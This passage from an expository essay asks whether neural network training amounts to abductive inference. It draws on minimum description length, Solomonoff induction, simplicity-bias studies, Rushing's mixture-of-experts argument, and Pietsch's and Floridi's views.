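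Findings differ on how much the quality of the model's proposals matters. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference in their experiments with FunSearch. They thought the model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, working code with an occasional good idea. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved with stronger models. The two findings are compatible, because FunSearch could make up for weak proposals by trying a million versions of a short function, which would be impractical when a single test takes hours.

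The results of the planning experiment depended even more on the model, because each model had only 25 attempts per domain and received no feedback. With the same prompt and planner, DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 373 tasks, while 283 were solved by those of DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length before answering. Heuristics from a much smaller model trained to imitate R1 solved 214, fewer than the FF heuristic did, and almost two-thirds of them crashed on every training task.

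## Is training a form of abduction?

Codey could propose packing rules for FunSearch because training had already turned a great deal of human code into weights. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what kind of inference that earlier step was. The argument for calling it abduction runs as follows:

1. Many different functions fit any finite set of training examples.
2. Training returns one of them, and it usually fits new examples as well.
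3. This happens because training favours compact accounts of how the data arose.
4. Choosing a hypothesis because it accounts compactly for the evidence is abduction.

Many functions can fit the same data, which philosophers call underdetermination. Nanda's network trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113. Each of the other 8,939 pairs could have any of 113 answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of those functions is addition modulo 113. Researchers have observed that training usually generalises, with exceptions such as the networks that memorised 95% of a table and failed on the rest. The claims about compactness and about what counts as abduction are harder to establish.

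### Counting the bits

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 that we should choose the hypothesis with the smallest total

L(h) + L(D|h)

where L(h) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis h, and L(D|h) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has h. This is the principle of minimum description length.

Suppose you want to send the answers to Nanda's 3,830 training pairs to a friend who already has the pairs. If all 113 possible answers are equally likely, each one takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits. You could instead send a rule as program code, at 8 bits per character, plus any information about the answers that the rule doesn't supply. The addition rule, "a+b if a+b<113 else a+b-113", has 27 characters, so it takes 216 bits.

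| Hypothesis | L(h) | L(D\|h) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer is equally likely | 56 | 26,100 | about 26,200 |
| a + b if that is below 113, otherwise any answer | 216 | 12,900 | about 13,200 |
| The full addition rule | 216 | 0 | 216 |
| A list of the 3,830 training answers | 26,100 | 0 | about 26,100 |
| A table of all 12,769 answers | 87,100 | 0 | about 87,100 |

The half-finished rule is no longer than the full one, but it doesn't determine about 1,900 of the answers, which you would have to send separately. The list of training answers fits the data perfectly but is useless for any other pair. The complete table is always right but is 400 times longer than the rule.

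With very few examples, the list of answers is shorter than the rule. Thirty-one answers take 211 bits, which is less than the rule takes, and thirty-two take 218, which is more. Varma's critical dataset size for grokking comes from the same comparison, with squared weights in place of bits.

### The same sum in Bayes' rule

An efficient code uses short messages for likely events. The ideal length for an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits, so an event with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Conversely, we can give a hypothesis of L(h) bits the prior probability P(h) = 2^−L(h), its probability before we look at the data. A hypothesis that is 10 bits longer than another then starts out 1,024 times less probable.

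Bayes' rule gives the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

P(h|D) = P(h) × P(D|h) / P(D)

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(h|D) = L(h) + L(D|h) + log₂ P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis. The hypothesis with the shortest total description is therefore also the most probable one.

Ordinary training already includes one of the two terms in this sum. A language model's loss for each word is −log q, so its total loss over the training text is L(D|h), apart from the choice of unit. The weight decay penalty resembles the other term. Rushing (2025) notes in *Peirce in the Machine* that a prior centred on zero works the same way, because it gives lower probability to models with large parameters.

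Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to inference to the best explanation. Floridi and colleagues report that some, including Peter Lipton, regard such inference as an informal version of Bayesian reasoning. Igor Douven disagrees because he thinks a good explanation deserves extra credence that neither P(h) nor P(D|h) includes, so on his view the most compact hypothesis need not be the one we should infer.

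The formula is also difficult to apply to real networks. The connections into and out of the 512 units in Nanda's network have about 131,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up 4.2 million bits, nearly fifty times as much as the complete table. Anyone who says the network found a compact rule has to measure the rule's length by something other than the number of bits in the weights.

### Solomonoff induction

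The mathematician Ray Solomonoff laid the groundwork for one such measure in the 1960s by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis. His method gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L and drops the programs that contradict the data. It then predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions of the remaining programs in proportion to their weights.

This method, Solomonoff induction, guarantees a limit on total loss. The combined vote includes the right program h with weight 2^−L(h), so it gives the data a probability of at least 2^−L(h) × P(D|h). Its total loss in bits is therefore at most L(h) + L(D|h), the same sum as before. If the answers follow a 216-bit rule exactly, the total loss never exceeds 216 bits, no matter how many questions there are.

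No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, since no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever produce an answer. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, discuss whether training a large network is a practical approximation. Lucius's argument begins with programs of a fixed length, say 300 bits, all equally likely. A rule that needs 216 of those bits leaves 84 free, so 2^84 programs follow it. A rule that needs 226 bits leaves 74 free, so 1,024 times fewer programs follow it. Simple rules therefore dominate without any built-in preference for simplicity. Lucius suggests that the same is true of networks, with settings of the weights in place of programs.

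A unit with two inputs is small enough to check this by hand. Let it answer "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and "no" otherwise, and let each of the three numbers be −1, 0 or 1. That gives 27 settings:

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always "no" | 12 |
| Always "yes" | 4 |
| "A and B", "A or B", "A but not B" and eight others | 1 each |
| "Exactly one of A and B" and two others | 0 |

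More than half of the settings compute a function that ignores its inputs. If we measure a function's length by −log₂ of its share of the settings, "always no" is 1.2 bits long and "A and B" is 4.8. This measure also resolves the difficulty with Nanda's network, because four million bits of weights can encode a short function if a great many other settings compute the same one.

### Training as a search for programs

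Some researchers go further and suspect that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is a workable form of program synthesis. Program synthesis is an automatic search for a program that fits given examples. A "program" here is any procedure that combines simple steps, each using only a few earlier results. Nanda's trigonometric procedure is the clearest example of a program that training found by itself, though researchers have not found such a tidy description for most networks.

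An experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, gives less direct support. They trained standard image classifiers on photographs with correct labels, and the same kinds of network on photographs with random labels. The networks learned both sets almost perfectly, but only training on correct labels helped them classify new pictures. They evidently had enough capacity to memorise everything, so limited capacity cannot explain why they generalised from the correct labels. The difference makes sense if training favours short programs, because correct labels follow a pattern, while random ones have no description shorter than a list.

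Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested the preference for simple functions more directly in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*. They studied functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, almost all of them complicated. They estimated how often a network with random weights computes each function, treated this as a Bayesian prior, and combined it with how well the functions fitted the training data. The result accurately predicted which functions networks reached through ordinary training. As complexity increased, the prior probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions grew, so the complicated functions did not dominate despite vastly outnumbering the simple ones. When Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by changing the spread of the initial weights, the networks generalised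 worse from simple patterns.

This is good evidence of a simplicity bias, and it suggests that the bias comes largely from the design of the network rather than from gradient descent. But the evidence comes from small networks and yes-or-no functions, where researchers can measure complexity, and nobody can do the same calculation for a language model.

The main objection in the discussion with Lucius and colleagues comes from Dmitry, who argues that gradient descent cannot find some very simple rules. For example, a rule might take 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, and output whether the sum of a hidden subset of them is odd. Fifty bits are enough to specify the subset, and ordinary linear algebra can find it from slightly more than 50 examples. But a guess that misclassifies just one input as in or out of the subset still gives the correct answer only half the time. Gradient descent depends on small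 improvements, and here there are none until the whole subset is right.

Dmitry concludes that training finds an efficient solution only if a path of gradual improvements leads to it from the network's starting point. Lucius accepts this and describes his own account as a simplified first approximation. So training favours rules that are both compact and reachable. Human inquiry may have a similar limit, but people can notice that guessing isn't working and switch to another method, such as linear algebra.

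### Rushing on hypotheses built from parts

So far the argument has been about choosing among hypotheses. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) divides abduction into generating candidate explanations and selecting the best one. It reports that most scholars take Peirce to have meant generation, whereas Harman wrote mainly about selection. Training that comes close to minimising L(h) + L(D|h) resembles the selection Harman described, with fit and compactness as the only criteria. This resemblance does not show that training can generate hypotheses.

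Rushing, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, argues that a kind of network called a mixture of experts performs abduction. It contains several smaller models, the experts, and a gate that weights each expert according to the input. Many large language models use this design. Rushing compares it with Bayesian model averaging, which also combines the predictions of many models but gives each a fixed weight based on the model's probability given the data.

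For example, any fixed weighted average of the lines y = x and y = −x is another straight line. But a gate can use y = −x for negative inputs and y = x for positive ones, which produces a V shape.

Rushing uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension to compare such methods in general. It is the largest number of points for which a class of models can reproduce every possible assignment of "yes" and "no". For example, models that cut a line at one place and answer "yes" on one side and "no" on the other have dimension 2. They can reproduce every assignment for two points but not for three, because they cannot answer "yes, no, yes".

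Rushing proves that a mixture of n experts, each from a class of dimension m, has a dimension of at least n × m. The theorem applies when the input is a single number, the gate picks exactly one expert for each input, and shifting any expert along the number line gives another expert in the same class. Two cutting models illustrate the proof. Given four points, the gate sends the two leftmost to one expert and the other two to the other. Each expert can reproduce any answers for its own pair, so together they can reproduce all 16 combinations.

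The theorem alone does not rank mixtures above averages, because the upper limit Rushing cites for averages of n models is also roughly n × m, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. He adds that many averages fall far short of this limit, as the straight lines do.

His experiments show the gap in practice. In the first, the data followed curves of increasing complexity, from straight lines to polynomials of degree 5. Mixtures of two to four straight-line models predicted new points at least as well as a Bayesian average of straight lines, with the greatest advantage on the most complex curves. In the second, the models classified points as above or below such a curve. The two methods performed about equally well when the boundary was a straight line. On harder boundaries, the Bayesian averages did only modestly better than chance, while the mixtures stayed accurate, though the accuracy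 of the two-model mixture fell somewhat.

Rushing connects the mixture of experts to Peirce's 1901 advice, which he called "Caution", to break a hypothesis into parts and test them in an order that quickly narrows the possibilities. Peirce illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which twenty well-chosen questions can single out one thing among a million. Similarly, the gate in a mixture of experts divides a problem into regions that simple experts can handle. In Rushing's view, the mixture performs abduction as well as induction because it constructs a new hypothesis from simpler ones, whereas Bayesian averaging only weighs the hypotheses it already has.

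The experiments support Rushing's claim that mixtures can express more, but the inference from this to abduction is weaker. Someone chooses the number of experts, their type and the type of gate before training begins, and these choices determine which combinations are possible. The V shape was therefore among the possible hypotheses from the start, just as every straight line was for the Bayesian. Rushing himself expects the advantage to disappear if the Bayesian gets suitable models, and he suggests combining the two methods. If a Bayesian can average over mixtures of experts, the methods differ in how many hypotheses they consider and how they search, rather than in the kind of inference.

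He can fairly answer that the list exists only in principle. Training assembled the V shape from parts in response to the data, and nobody wrote it down beforehand. Pople's program assembled "liver abscess" from supplied parts in much the same way. But by that standard, ordinary networks construct hypotheses too, since two ReLU units can produce the same V.

### Induction or falsification

Pietsch rejects the idea that training involves hypotheses in any important sense. He calls training variational induction, a method of finding out what matters by varying the circumstances. For example, to learn which switch controls a ceiling light, you flip one switch at a time and see whether the light changes. Any switch that doesn't change it is irrelevant.

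Training data contain such comparisons by accident. Pietsch adds three variants to his example sentence about "dog" and "Hund". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the final word to "chien", replacing "dog" with "cat" changes it to "Katze", and replacing "word" with "token" leaves it as "Hund". A model that ignores the language or the animal will get at least one variant wrong, as will a model that treats the difference between "word" and "token" as important. A model with lower loss therefore tends to be better at distinguishing changes that affect the final word from those that don't.

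On this account, variety in the data should help more than repetition. Developers routinely delete duplicate sentences from training text, and Pietsch cites research at Google which found that this speeds up training and improves the model. This finding fits poorly with the older view of induction as counting repeated cases.

But the variety in the training data eventually runs out, leaving more than one possible explanation. Suppose the only evidence is one sentence with "word", "dog" and "German" that ends in "Hund", and another with "token", "cat" and "French" that ends in "chat". Any one of the three changes, or any combination of them, could explain the different ending, which leaves seven possibilities. Pietsch says that something then has to select a simple model, and he points to layers that force the network to compress because they have fewer units than the layers before them. This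 probably cannot be the whole mechanism, because the same layers in Zhang's networks had enough capacity to memorise random labels.

Pietsch considers an automatic preference for simplicity compatible with induction. Harman would reply that choosing among accounts that fit equally well is what he meant by inference to the best explanation, and that induction is a case of it. Much of this disagreement is about words, but part of it is about how much a network assumes about its subject. Pietsch thinks that the network's designers make assumptions only about the process of inference, not about language itself, so the model comes almost mechanically from the data.

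A third reading goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by proposing bold hypotheses and trying to refute them. Pietsch reports that Buchholz and Raidl (2025) argue that networks learn this way, because training refutes hypotheses and selects new ones partly for their simplicity. Pietsch replies that gradient descent does not produce bold hypotheses. It changes the weights slightly after each batch of examples, whereas a refuted hypothesis should be discarded.

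His reply is convincing for gradient descent. In the addition networks, the general rule gradually replaced the memorised answers, and no single example refuted anything. Popper's description fits other programs much better. The system that wrote programs for the ARC puzzles discarded any that got an example wrong, and EURISKO discarded design rules that a simulated battle had contradicted.

### What Floridi and colleagues deny

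Floridi and colleagues focus on language models that have finished training. In their example, a user's car won't start on a cold morning, and the model suggests a weak battery or thick oil, then settles on the battery. In their view, the model is only continuing the text in a likely way, even though its answer looks like inference to the best explanation. It has learned the form and usual content of such explanations from the many that people have written.

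Floridi and colleagues draw their strongest evidence from models' wrong explanations. A model may invent a medical syndrome or a study to support its answer, and it tends to offer some explanation even when a careful person would ask for more information. They therefore think that models supply candidate explanations without checking them against reality, and that people or additional tools have to do the checking.

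One can accept all this and still call training abduction, because answering a question and adjusting the weights are different processes. Training includes the kind of check that Floridi and colleagues find missing. After every prediction, the loss compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next, and gradient descent corrects the weights. Similarly, a physician who recites a textbook diagnosis isn't reasoning abductively, but whoever first worked it out may have been.

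The check has an important limit, as another of their examples shows. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. Its training would have compared its predictions with astrological texts, never with the planets. If training infers an explanation here, it is an explanation of why people wrote those texts, and "astrologers believe this" is enough. The best explanation of a text has to get the world right only when the text depends closely on the facts, as the distances to City 50337 did.

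### Limits of the comparison

A network can learn only functions that its design can express. No weights will make the single unit above compute "exactly one of A and B". Pietsch shows that adding a layer solves this by subtracting "A and B" from "A or B", and large networks can express far more functions than anyone could list. Peirce thought that people are also limited in the hypotheses that occur to them. He believed we must have some natural talent for guessing, because otherwise we would never find the right explanation among so many. A fixed design therefore doesn't rule out abduction, but it does mean that part of the credit belongs to the designer, who also chooses the network's inputs, just as somebody had to choose BACON's two columns.

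A more serious limit is that the loss rewards prediction rather than explanation. A barometer's needle predicts storms very well but doesn't explain them, and a network trained on needle readings and weather reports can predict storms without learning what causes them. Vafa's transformer likewise did not need a force to make its predictions. The best reply is that explanations become more useful for prediction as the data become more varied. One law of gravity describes orbits, tides and falling stones more briefly than three separate rules do, and a few records of broken barometers would make the needle a poor predictor. This reply is plausible and fits Pietsch's emphasis on variety. But it makes explanation a by-product of predicting certain kinds of data, whereas Kepler and Newton were looking for an explanation.

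Peirce's pattern also includes a stated hypothesis, which training does not produce. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes an old contrast by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn between learning by "adjusting parameters" and learning by "framing hypotheses and evaluating them against evidence". He holds that today's networks learn by adjusting parameters, and notes that, unlike Bayesian models of learning, they don't need anyone to spell out the possible hypotheses in advance. One can answer that a hypothesis may guide behaviour before anyone puts it into words. Nanda's team wrote down the rule that their network followed, and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could output "Paris". Still, Peirce's conclusion is that there is reason to *suspect* that a hypothesis is true, and Kepler could treat the ellipse as a suspicion while he checked it. A network's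 probabilities express uncertainty about the next word, but nothing in the weights marks one regularity as a conjecture and another as well established.

Ordinary training also doesn't seek out evidence the way INTERNIST-1 did with its questions and EURISKO did with its simulated battles. A network receives whatever examples come next. Training could still perform abduction without seeking evidence, because Peirce assigned the testing of hypotheses to deduction and induction. Fresh examples also test the current weights, whether or not anyone chose them for that purpose, and Rushing sees this feedback as close to Peirce's view that forming and testing hypotheses go together. Some systems do produce their own evidence. AlphaZero chose the moves that led to its next training positions, though within a procedure that people had designed around the network.

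Finally, a rule that is simple for a network may be false. The length of a description depends on the language we use, and for Nanda's network, adding with cosines was simpler than subtracting 113. In Solomonoff induction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If a program of 1,000 bits can translate one programming language into another, no hypothesis can be more than 1,000 bits longer in the second. A true rule that saves a tenth of a bit per example makes up for that after 10,000 examples. This argument holds only if the true rule predicts the data better than its rivals. For example, more of the old bird names would never have settled which century the writer lived in, but one sentence about a telephone might have.
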